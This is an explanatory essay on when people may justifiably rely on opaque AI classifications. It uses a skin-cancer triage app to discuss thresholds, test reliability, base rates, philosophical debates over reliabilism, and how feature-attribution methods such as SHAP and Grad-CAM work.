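# Trusting AI classifications and recommendations that users cannot reconstruct or audit

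## What it means to trust, explain, reconstruct and audit an AI output

People act on AI outputs that they cannot work out for themselves. A doctor sees a risk flag on a patient's record, a loan officer sees a credit score, a recruiter works down a ranked list. Often the person who acts cannot follow how the system got from its input to its output, cannot repeat the calculation, and knows nobody who has checked it. For that person, the system contains an *opaque model*, one whose route from input to output they cannot follow because it is secret, too technical or too complex. Philosophers of science, researchers in human–computer interaction and regulators have all asked when acting on such an output is justified. They use "trust", "reliance" and "transparency" in different senses, so these terms need defining first.

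Some phone apps, for example, classify a photographed mole as suspicious or harmless and recommend whether the user should see a doctor.

### From a photograph to a recommendation

The input is a photograph, which the software processes as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. Real apps tend to check the picture first. SkinVision, a Dutch app evaluated in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, tests whether the photo is sharp, whether the lesion is centred and whether it stands out from the surrounding skin. The picture then goes to a classifier, usually a convolutional neural network, which passes it through many layers of small numerical filters. Developers set the numbers in those filters (the weights) by training the network on a large collection of labelled pictures.

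The output is a score, say 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. To turn the score into a label, someone has to choose a threshold. The app then displays "suspicious" for scores at or above the threshold and "harmless" for scores below it. Lowering the threshold raises the app's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that it flags, and reduces its *specificity*, the share of other lesions that it correctly labels "harmless".

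Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, tested DERM, a system used in Britain's National Health Service that analyses close-up pictures of skin lesions taken through a lens attached to a phone. Its maker, Skin Analytics, part-funded the study and employs several of the authors. The team ran one version of the system on the same 789 lesions, 67 of them cancers, at different threshold settings. At the main study setting, DERM flagged 182 lesions and caught 61 of the cancers, a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 83.2%. At the setting used in live clinics, it flagged 256 and caught 63, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 73.3%. The clinics' setting therefore caught two more cancers but produced 72 more false alarms. One melanoma was labelled "benign" at the study setting and "melanoma" at the clinics' setting, although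 neither the picture nor the network had changed.

Where the threshold belongs depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose that the score $p$ is a well-calibrated probability, so that of all moles scoring 0.07, seven in a hundred are cancers. (Raw network scores often fail this condition.) If a missed cancer costs $C_m$ and a needless visit to the doctor costs $C_f$, flagging the mole is the cheaper choice in expectation whenever

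$$p \, C_m > (1-p)\, C_f, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is fifty times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/51, about 2%, and the mole with score 0.07 counts as suspicious. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9% and the same mole counts as harmless. The photograph does not determine that ratio. The Dutch doctors in *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population*, a 2025 interview study, described the harms that go into it, with false reassurance and a delayed visit on one side and anxiety on the other.

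A recommendation requires judgement beyond the label. Users in the SkinVision study could be advised to see a doctor urgently, see one within four weeks, keep an eye on the lesion without worrying, or take another picture. A team of dermatologists looked at every photo and could adjust the network's assessment within 48 hours. Good advice also depends on facts outside the picture, such as the patient's other moles. A user can therefore accept the label but reasonably reject the recommendation.

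Advice that suits one user may also work less well as a policy. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, a 2025 preprint funded by SkinVision and a health insurer, reports a trial in which researchers randomly gave some of 19,009 insured people free access to the app. After a year, 2.7% of that group had a recorded skin cancer, compared with 2.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Claims for benign lesions rose from 2.6% to 3.9%, an increase that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

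### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on people and machines mostly treats *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what one needs when it might not. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may have to rely on a system they think little of. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI is "terrible at math" but used it anyway, in one case because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Someone might likewise rely on the mole app despite distrusting it if the next free appointment with a dermatologist is three months away. Changing how much people trust a system does not reliably improve how they rely on it either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points to earlier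 work in which lowering people's trust risked making them avoid the system altogether, without helping them tell good outputs from bad.

*Trustworthiness* is a property of the system and does not depend on whether anyone trusts it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties it to a "contract", which is something stated that the system is supposed to do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. For example, "flags melanomas on skin like mine, photographed with my phone" and "keeps my photos private" are separate contracts, and an app may keep either without the other. People can also trust someone or something untrustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, whose patients very probably trusted her during the more than twenty years she practised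 as a psychiatrist without any medical qualification.

Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness. If someone secretly replaced the app's network with a much worse one, trust based on published test results or experience with the app would eventually fall as performance worsened. Trust based on a polished interface would stay the same, which shows that it was unwarranted from the start. Jacovi and colleagues accept the slightly odd consequence that a user's trust in an excellent app can be unwarranted, in which case the user is just lucky that the app is good.

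They allow two routes to warranted trust. A person may see how the model reasons and find that it matches good reasoning on the task, or may see how well it does in tests. Test results only help if the tested cases resemble the ones the person will bring, so a trial on close-up clinic photographs is rather weak evidence of how the model will do on a dim bathroom snapshot. The causal test is also hard to apply to an individual, because asking people whether they trust an app does not reveal what their trust depends on.

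*Appropriate reliance* means following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and *overreliance* means following it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is difficult for the owner of the mole. To override a mistaken "harmless" result, she needs some sign that it is wrong, but she is using the app because she cannot judge moles. Counting correct decisions also does not show whether users were justified in relying on the output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) contrasts a user who accepts a correct output after looking at the evidence with one who accepts it because the interface encourages deference.

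Many philosophers use "trust" and "reliance" differently. In the account Durán and Pozzi survey, reliance is itself an expectation that something will perform, and trust is reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. When a lamp fails, its owner is disappointed but has no grounds to feel betrayed. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that nobody can properly trust an AI system. For the mole app, this is mostly a dispute about the word "trust", because the user still has to decide whether to act on a result of "harmless".

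### Opacity

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The definition is deliberately relative to the person and the time. The mole app's network may be more opaque to its user than to the engineer who built it, and more opaque to that engineer on the day of release than after a year of study. Which elements are relevant also varies, as when one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

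Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought that most computational science was essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and numerous for any person or group to work through. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to large language models, because neither users nor engineers can follow the steps that lead to an output in real time. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2020) argues that opacity comes in degrees. This seems right for the mole app, since people can know a good deal about the training pictures and the threshold but almost nothing about a given filter in the middle of the network.

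*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates three common sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical literacy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms at the scale at which they are useful. The mole app can have all three. The company may keep its network confidential. If it published the network, most users could not read it, and an expert who could would still face an enormous number of multiplications, none of which means anything in terms of moles. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks in general: people have access to the operations, but there are too many to survey and the individual ones are hard to interpret. Publishing the network would remove the secrecy, and a competent friend could supply the missing expertise, but neither would do much about the complexity. *Explaining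 Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the person's limitations at all.

Relying on an opaque model may still be justified. Philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what goes on inside it, and most people read a digital thermometer without knowing how it works. Defenders of computational reliabilism, the view that a suitably reliable process can justify belief in its results, hold that opaque models should be treated the same way as instruments.

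### Four questions about one output

Suppose the app has just labelled a mole harmless. Someone who wonders whether to believe it could be asking any of these:

1. Is the system usually right?
2. Why did the model produce this output?
3. Can anyone repeat the output?
4. Can an outsider check the system?

People call a system "transparent" when any one of these questions has a good answer, even though the others may have none.

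Test results answer the first question, but the answer depends on the test. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* cites a sensitivity of 87–95% and a specificity of 70–78% for SkinVision's network. The preprint on the Dutch trial lists four prospective studies of the app, with sensitivities from 57% to 87% and specificities from 27% to 83%. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), the app flagged 224 of 1,204 pigmented lesions, while dermatologists found nine suspicious.

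A system can also be usually right about one label but not the other. At the clinics' setting in the study by Marsden and colleagues, about 99% of the lesions that DERM passed as not cancerous were not cancer, but only about a quarter of those it flagged as cancer were cancerous. All of these figures describe groups of lesions, so a user can't tell from them why a particular mole got its label.

An *explanation* answers the second question by telling a person why the model produced an output. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation, as with a checklist of five yes-or-no questions about the mole. For a neural network, developers usually compute an explanation separately, such as a *feature attribution*, which assigns each part of the photo a number for its contribution to the score. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed,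 but it can look plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. For the melanoma whose label flipped, a perfect map of the important pixels would have left out the threshold, which made the difference between "benign" and "melanoma".

To answer the third question, someone has to *reconstruct* the output, which means reproducing it from the recorded input, model version and settings. Humphreys's point that no human can reproduce such computations is about working through them by hand. A computer can rerun a network that nobody understands if someone kept the right records, but often nobody did. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss systems that give a different output for the same input after an update, when users cannot tell why. They note that the information that would help is sometimes buried in technical documents and sometimes missing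 because the system never logged it. The records also need to include the threshold. Without it, an investigator who had the photo and the network could not tell which label the melanoma patient would have received.

The fourth question calls for an *audit*, a check of the system's behaviour or workings by someone other than its provider. An auditor with *query access* can only submit inputs and read outputs. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) used this kind of access to test popular consumer apps on 102 selected images, half of them malignant. An auditor with *full access* can also inspect weights, code and data.

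If the mole app's provider publishes everything, outsiders can audit the app and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat its outputs, but everyone may still be unable to say why it called a particular mole harmless. A secretive provider's app might instead store a feature attribution with every result. If the app labels a mole harmless in March, and the company replaces the network and deletes the old one in April, the patient still has an explanation, but nobody can repeat the output or test whether the explanation was faithful. Repeatability guarantees little by itself, because an app can label the same melanoma harmless every time.

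### Whose decision, and where the model runs

The *provider* supplies the system, the *user* acts on its output, and the *decision subject* is the person whom the decision concerns. Someone who checks her own mole with an app at home is both user and decision subject. If her family doctor runs the app during an appointment, the doctor is the user and she is the decision subject, which changes what each of them needs from the app. In Jacovi and colleagues' example of credit scoring, the loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks losing a loan he deserves. Durán and Pozzi mention NarxCare, a set of algorithms used in American healthcare to score patients' risk of misusing opioids. The physician sees the score, and the patient may find that the physician no longer believes what she says about her pain. An explanation that helps the physician decide whether to follow the score may not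 help the patient dispute it. Buijsman separates arguments for explainability based on the needs of decision-makers from those based on the needs of the people who receive the decision.

The word "local" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A *single-case explanation* explains one output, and the technical literature calls it a "local explanation". An *on-device model* runs on the user's own phone, camera, sensor or computer, and people often say that it runs "locally". Where a model runs does not determine whether its outputs come with explanations. Running a model on a phone does not make it less opaque to the phone's owner either, because she still cannot read its weights. An overnight update can also replace them.

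## Whether tested reliability is enough without an explanation

Suppose the woman using the app to check her mole has seen good test results for it but doesn't know why it labelled her mole harmless. Several philosophers think that test results can be enough without an explanation. They draw on *process reliabilism*, a theory Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and a reliabilist counts the resulting belief as justified because people usually recognise faces correctly.

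Applied to opaque models, the argument runs:

1. If a process is reliable, people are justified in believing its outputs.
2. People can establish that a model is reliable without seeing how it gets from input to output.
3. So a model's opacity does not stop people from being justified in believing its outputs.

### The case for doing without explanations

Alex John London made the best-known medical version of this argument in 2019. As Buijsman reports it, London points out that doctors have often lacked any theory of why their treatments work, and asks why software should meet a higher standard. He adds that insisting on explanations can hurt people, because a hospital that picks a more explainable but less accurate system leaves some patients undiagnosed and puts others through needless tests.

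That harm arises only if the explainable system is less accurate. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy, so London's argument applies where someone has shown that the opaque model does better on the task at hand.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which Buijsman also summarises, argues that the needs behind calls for explanations can be met in other ways. If doctors want a justification for believing an output, the system's reliability provides it. To detect discrimination, an investigator can compare outcomes across groups without examining the network, for example by checking how often the mole app misses cancers on dark skin. Krishnan thinks a doctor can combine her own judgement with the system's output if she knows which features the system considered. Buijsman doubts this, because people who saw scores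 for the importance of each feature made little or no better use of the outputs.

The most developed version is *computational reliabilism*, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting that a dose is right because the system is reliable and produces trustworthy results most of the time.

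Durán and Jongsma also object to the alternative of relying on explanations. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap meant to show how the first program classified a skin lesion. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program may be as opaque to her as the first. This objection seems right about explanations from a separate program, but it has much less force against an interpretable model, such as a five-question checklist, because the doctor can follow its reasoning without a second program.

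### What makes a system reliable

Computational reliabilism needs an account of how anyone could tell that a system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four "reliability indicators" from work on simulations. The right-hand column below applies each to the mole app.

| Indicator | What it involves | For the mole app |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with real-world data | Comparing labels with biopsy results |
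| Robustness analysis | Checking whether a result is an artefact of the model | Checking whether the label survives a small change of lighting |
| History of successful and failed implementations | Looking at how similar designs and methods have fared | Looking at how earlier skin apps performed in use |
| Expert knowledge | Drawing on specialists' judgement when building and assessing the system | Having dermatologists review the training labels |

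In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) sorts a longer list into three groups: technical performance, the model's connection to established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny of its outputs by the relevant research community. He thinks good technical performance is necessary but never sufficient, and illustrates this with a notorious face classifier.

In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a convolutional network on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest people who had been convicted or were wanted. The network labelled each face "criminal" or "non-criminal" and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.954, which is the chance that a random "criminal" photo scores higher than a random "non-criminal" one. Durán describes this less precisely as about 95% of labels being right. To rule out overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained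 the network on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%.

Durán still calls the classifier unreliable. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's categories have no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

A sceptic could reply that Durán assumes his conclusion in how he uses the word "reliable". If the network really sorted 95% of new faces correctly, most of its outputs would be true, whatever criminologists thought of them. I tentatively suggest a better reading of Durán, which is that people can use background knowledge to judge which test results are likely to hold up.

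Nothing known about faces and crime suggests that the score would hold for different photos, and Durán himself wonders whether it would hold for a larger and more diverse collection.

To use background knowledge in this way, people have to know something about the model. Critics of Wu and Zhang's model knew that its only input was an image of a face. A dermatologist may know that colour and shape matter in melanoma, but this supports her trust in the app only if she has some reason to think that its network responds to the mole's colour and shape and not to something else in the picture. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They add transparency to the list of indicators and call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

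Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give a more workable version, in which developers hand assessors a "construction model". This document lists the system's main parts, how they interact, what problems the developers foresee in use and what they have done about them. Without it, an assessor has little idea what kinds of error to test for. So people can establish reliability without an explanation of each output, but the claim that they can do so without any information about how the system works looks much weaker.

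Durán acknowledges that he has no general method for weighing the indicators or settling conflicts between them, and he expects the indicators to change over time. His theory would give little help to a hospital that has excellent validation data for a system but a poor record with similar ones.

### Reliable on which cases?

Durán calls a system reliable if it tends to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record on the wrong cases is weak evidence of reliability. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

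Skin-cancer models have a similar problem. Luc Thomas, a French dermatologist, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that most contests between doctors and the models did not resemble a real consultation. In June 2026 he, Julien Anriot and colleagues published a harder test in *JAMA Dermatology*, which included melanomas and ordinary moles as well as other cancers, benign growths that look like cancers, and very rare tumours.

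The test drew on 1,117 standardised cases, each with the patient's details, the history of the lesion, an ordinary photograph and a close-up taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin lens). Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians completed 1,092 rounds of it. The researchers also tested an older convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm, a much larger model trained on about two million images. The main task was to put each lesion into one of nine diagnostic categories. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives these results:

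| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details added | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with close-ups only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* had reported that PanDerm achieved state-of-the-art performance across 28 benchmarks and beat clinicians at detecting early melanoma. Both sets of results can be correct, since they concern different cases and tasks. A claim that a model is "better than doctors" therefore means little unless it specifies which doctors and which lesions.

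The ranking also depended on the question. When the task was only separating benign from malignant lesions, the close-up version of PanDerm did better than the physicians overall, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 against 0.65 and a specificity of 94% against 65%. The most experienced dermatologists still had the highest sensitivity. If PanDerm's two figures come from the same threshold, its sensitivity was about 70%, so it would have missed roughly three in ten cancers in this deliberately difficult set.

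*Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that many of the cancers missed by both versions of PanDerm were on acral skin, such as the palms and soles. The researchers suspect that public training collections contain too few acral melanomas. They also think the added photographs made PanDerm worse because the photographs were taken from further away than the ones it was trained on. The test was also limited, since most of the patients were of European origin and few had dark skin.

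A user at home is even further from these conditions, because she has no dermatoscope and takes the photo herself. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open question whether a model that works on telemedicine cases also works on photos that patients submit. There is also little evidence from ordinary use. *Revolutionizing dermatopathology using AI in skin diagnostics*, a scoping review, found no study that had validated its model prospectively at several centres. This lack of evidence weakens London's comparison with treatments that work for unknown reasons, at least where doctors trust those treatments because of trials in patients.

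### What test results imply about one label

Even if the test cases are the right ones, a user can easily misread the figures. Suppose that 1% of the moles that people photograph are malignant, and that the app has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of 10,000 moles, 100 are malignant and the app flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless moles, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 "suspicious" labels are right, or about 15%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $\pi$ of malignant moles,

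$$P(\text{malignant} \mid \text{"suspicious"}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.0495} \approx 0.15.$$

How often the app is right when it flags a mole depends heavily on the share of moles that are malignant. In a specialist clinic where that share is 10%, about 67% of the moles it flagged would be malignant, given the same sensitivity and specificity.

When 1% of moles are cancerous, the app gives the correct label 95% of the time, so it meets the requirement that a reliable system be right "most of the time". But a program that labelled every mole harmless would be right 99% of the time and would never find a cancer. A reliabilist therefore has to assess the reliability of each kind of output separately. If the app labels a mole "suspicious", a user who concludes that it is cancer will be wrong 85% of the time, while one who concludes that the chance of cancer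 has risen from 1% to 15% has a justified belief.

The second belief is also enough to act on. A 15% chance of cancer is above both thresholds worked out earlier, 2% and 9%. About one "harmless" label in 940 is wrong, or 0.1%, which is well below both.

These sums assume that someone knows the error rates, and tests only estimate them. Suppose that the app makes no errors at all on 300 independent cases. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

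$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

A perfect score on 300 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Ten photos each of thirty moles would not count as 300 cases, because photos of the same mole are not independent. The bound also applies only to the version of the app that was tested and to cases drawn from the same mix.

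The bound is less reassuring when the disease is rare. If 1% of the 300 moles were malignant, the test included about three cancers. Even if the system caught all three, the same formula would put the upper bound on missed cancers at 63%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 cancers with no misses, which means testing about 30,000 moles if the testers recruit from the general population. The study of DERM by Marsden and colleagues included 67 cancers, so the upper bound would have been about 4% even if DERM had caught every one.

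Rare errors can also be much worse than common ones. Durán credits Humphreys with raising the problem of "statistically insignificant but serious errors", which hardly affect a system's error rate but may matter more than all the others. The mole app, for example, could miss a fast-growing melanoma of a type so rare that it may not appear in the test at all.

### Whose evidence is it?

Usually the company or a research team has the test results, but the user does not. Under pure process reliabilism, the user's belief is still justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody knows that it is.

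Schmidt and Blatt think an app's reliability alone does not help someone who has to decide what to do. She cannot tell from her own position whether the app is in fact reliable, so she needs reasons for thinking it is. They read computational reliabilism as a hybrid theory, in which the process must be reliable and a responsible person must also be able to give reasons for believing that it is. Most users cannot assess those reasons, so Schmidt and Blatt want *certifiers*, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to expert and public scrutiny. A user can then rely on the certifier's word, much as she relies on whoever approved her medicines.

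Relying on a certificate seems the most plausible way to extend the reliabilist argument to ordinary users, but it leaves much of the work of establishing reliability to the certifier. A certificate helps the user with the mole only if the certifier tested the current version on photos like hers. Schmidt and Blatt also think the required standard rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays may know it well enough if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but should check the hours if a mistake would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether high stakes change what a person knows or only what she should do. On either view, a user needs stronger evidence to ignore a changing mole than to ignore a blemish.

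Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science, raises a more basic objection. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, which she thinks is acceptable because they depend on people who can take responsibility for it. An AI system cannot, so scientists can only rely on it, and she calls this reliance "blind" because the system is opaque. She wants someone to be able to say, on request, what a classification was based on. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that she overlooks how opaque human beings are, and that people can take appropriate responsibility for what an opaque system does. Dermatologists are a fairly good example of his point. An experienced one may recognise a melanoma before she can say what gave it away, but she can still answer questions about it afterwards and lose her licence if she is careless. For an app, somebody at the company or the certifier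 has to take that responsibility.

Three philosophers have debated whether it can be appropriate to trust an AI system that cannot be explained. Sam Baron holds in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) that it can, given a sound inductive basis. Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that such systems cannot appropriately be trusted because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), arguing that his case is stronger than Fan allows.

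If trust means expecting the system to do what one needs, Baron's position is hard to reject. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why patients may trust a drug that did well in trials when no one yet understands how it works. But "given a sound inductive basis" is a demanding condition. For the mole app, that basis would have to include results on hundreds of cancers photographed by ordinary people with ordinary phones, and few users can point to such results.

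### An accurate model and a good decision

Buijsman argues that explanations are valuable even if only outcomes matter. In most high-stakes settings, a person decides whether to act on the model's output. People ignore correct outputs and accept wrong ones, so their decisions can be less accurate than the model. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake did no better with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. The mole app could have the same problem. If it flags 90% of cancers but only 70% of the users it warns go to a doctor, then only 63% of users with cancer go because of the app.

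Buijsman also argues that a decision procedure improves over time if people can challenge its errors and developers can find the causes. Sometimes the cause is easy to guess, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. For subtler errors, he thinks knowing why the model went wrong could lead to more targeted repairs. He admits this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to fix a network other than retraining it.

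A reliabilist can accept most of this by measuring the whole process by which a person arrives at a belief, including how she interprets the output. Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability belongs to this process. In their example, a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the system's limits treats that as a strong hint, while a new user may take it as certain. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for the engineer and an unreliable one for the new user. On this view, the right test of the mole app is a trial of people using it, like the Dutch one. Such a trial measures outcomes directly and doesn't require anyone to explain the app's labels.

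The reliabilist can also argue that Buijsman has shown a need for more than accuracy without showing that explanations meet it. Buijsman concedes that common kinds of computed explanation have helped little or not at all in experiments. He attributes this to poor explanations that leave people no better at predicting the system, and cites a few studies in which explanations tailored to the task did help. He also grants that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based objection to using it. His remaining objections concern people's ability to understand and contest decisions about their own lives, and do not depend on outcomes.

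The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly answering different questions. Buijsman asks when people may use a system, and explicitly makes no claim about when they may believe its outputs. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor needs justified belief to act, but that it is not sufficient. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, but it does not settle which of them is right.

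Acting on an accurate output can remove the conditions that made it accurate. Durán discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care these patients were already getting, while doctors had assumed that it compared patients under the same care. A hospital that sent patients with asthma home because of their low scores could have endangered them. Testing the model on more past records would not have revealed this danger, because the patients in those records had received that care.

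Buijsman proposes using opaque models where nobody has to choose between following and overruling them. He describes a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and a woman went on to further tests if either flagged it. This caught more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved a good deal of work. The owner of the mole could use her app similarly, and see a doctor if either she is worried or the app flags the mole. She would make some needless visits, but she would not skip a necessary one because of the app, provided that she decides whether she is worried before she looks at its label.

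## Explanations computed from the model, and whether they are faithful

Durán and Jongsma objected that a doctor who receives a heatmap needs a further reason to believe it. Evidence that the heatmap is faithful would be one good reason. But explanation methods compute different things, so any test of faithfulness has to start from what the method computes.

### What the main methods compute

LIME and SHAP are *perturbation methods*, which alter the input and record how the score changes. To explain one mole's label, LIME divides the photo into patches, greys out random selections of them and runs the model on the altered photos, often a thousand times or more. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, with one coefficient per patch, and lets the photos closest to the original count most. The coefficients are the attributions, and the weighted sum is a much simpler model that approximates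 the full one for photos similar to the original. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between the photo's score and a reference score among the patches.

*Gradient methods* need the network's weights. The gradient of the score $f$ with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal, because a score near its maximum hardly responds to small changes. Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often an entirely black one, to the photo $x$. The attribution of pixel $j$ is

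$$(x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the photo as a coarse grid of filter responses. It weights each filter by how strongly the score depends on it, adds up the weighted responses in each cell, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photo. The result is a heatmap with a red patch over part of the mole.

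A program can also look for similar past cases. It runs a collection of labelled photos through the network, stores the activations from a late layer for each one, and displays the photos whose activations are closest to those for the new photo. The user might see four melanomas and one harmless mole, but she can't tell whether the activations are close because of colour, shape or lighting.

A *counterfactual* describes a change to the input that would have changed the label, for example "had the border been regular, the label would have been harmless." A program usually searches for the smallest such change. With photographs, it also has to keep the altered picture realistic, because tiny changes scattered over many pixels can change a network's label without changing the border a dermatologist would see.

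An interpretable model needs no second program. (Language models can also write out reasons for their own outputs, but that is generated text and raises separate problems.)

| Method | Access it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Query access | Which patches matter in a simple approximation of the model near this photo? |
| SHAP | Query access and reference photos | How much of the gap between this score and the reference score belongs to each patch? |
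| Integrated gradients | Weights | How much of the gap between this score and the baseline image's score belongs to each pixel? |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and activations | Which regions raised the score for this label? |
| Similar past cases | Activations and a labelled collection | Which known cases produce similar activations? |
| Counterfactual | Query access, though gradients speed up the search | What change would have produced the other label? |
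| Interpretable model | The model itself | How does any input lead to its output? |

### A Shapley value worked by hand

SHAP's formula comes from Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. Suppose that the mole app used only two features and gave these scores:

| | Pale | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Regular border | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Irregular border | 0.30 | 0.80 |

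The woman's mole is dark and has an irregular border, so it scores 0.80. Compared with a pale, regular mole, its score is 0.70 higher. The border's share depends on when it enters the calculation. If it comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30. If it comes after the colour, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.80. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

$$\phi_{\text{border}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.10)+(0.80-0.20)\big] = 0.40,$$

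$$\phi_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.20-0.10)+(0.80-0.30)\big] = 0.30.$$

The two attributions add up to 0.70, the whole difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property *completeness*. The calculation needs the model's score for every subset of the features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP programs usually work from a sample of them.

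The attributions don't show how the two features work together. An irregular border alone adds 0.20 and a dark colour alone adds 0.10, so the mole would score 0.40 if their effects simply added up. The other 0.40 of its score comes from the combination, and the Shapley formula gives half of that to each feature. A different app might score 0.10 with neither feature, 0.50 with only an irregular border, 0.40 with only a dark colour and 0.80 with both. The features don't interact in this app, but the attributions are again 0.40 for the border and 0.30 for the colour.

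This matters when someone asks what would have changed the label. Suppose both apps label a mole "suspicious" if it scores 0.35 or more. A regular border would have lowered the woman's score to 0.20 in the original app, changing the label to "harmless", but only to 0.40 in the other app, where the mole would still have been "suspicious". Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell which app she is using.

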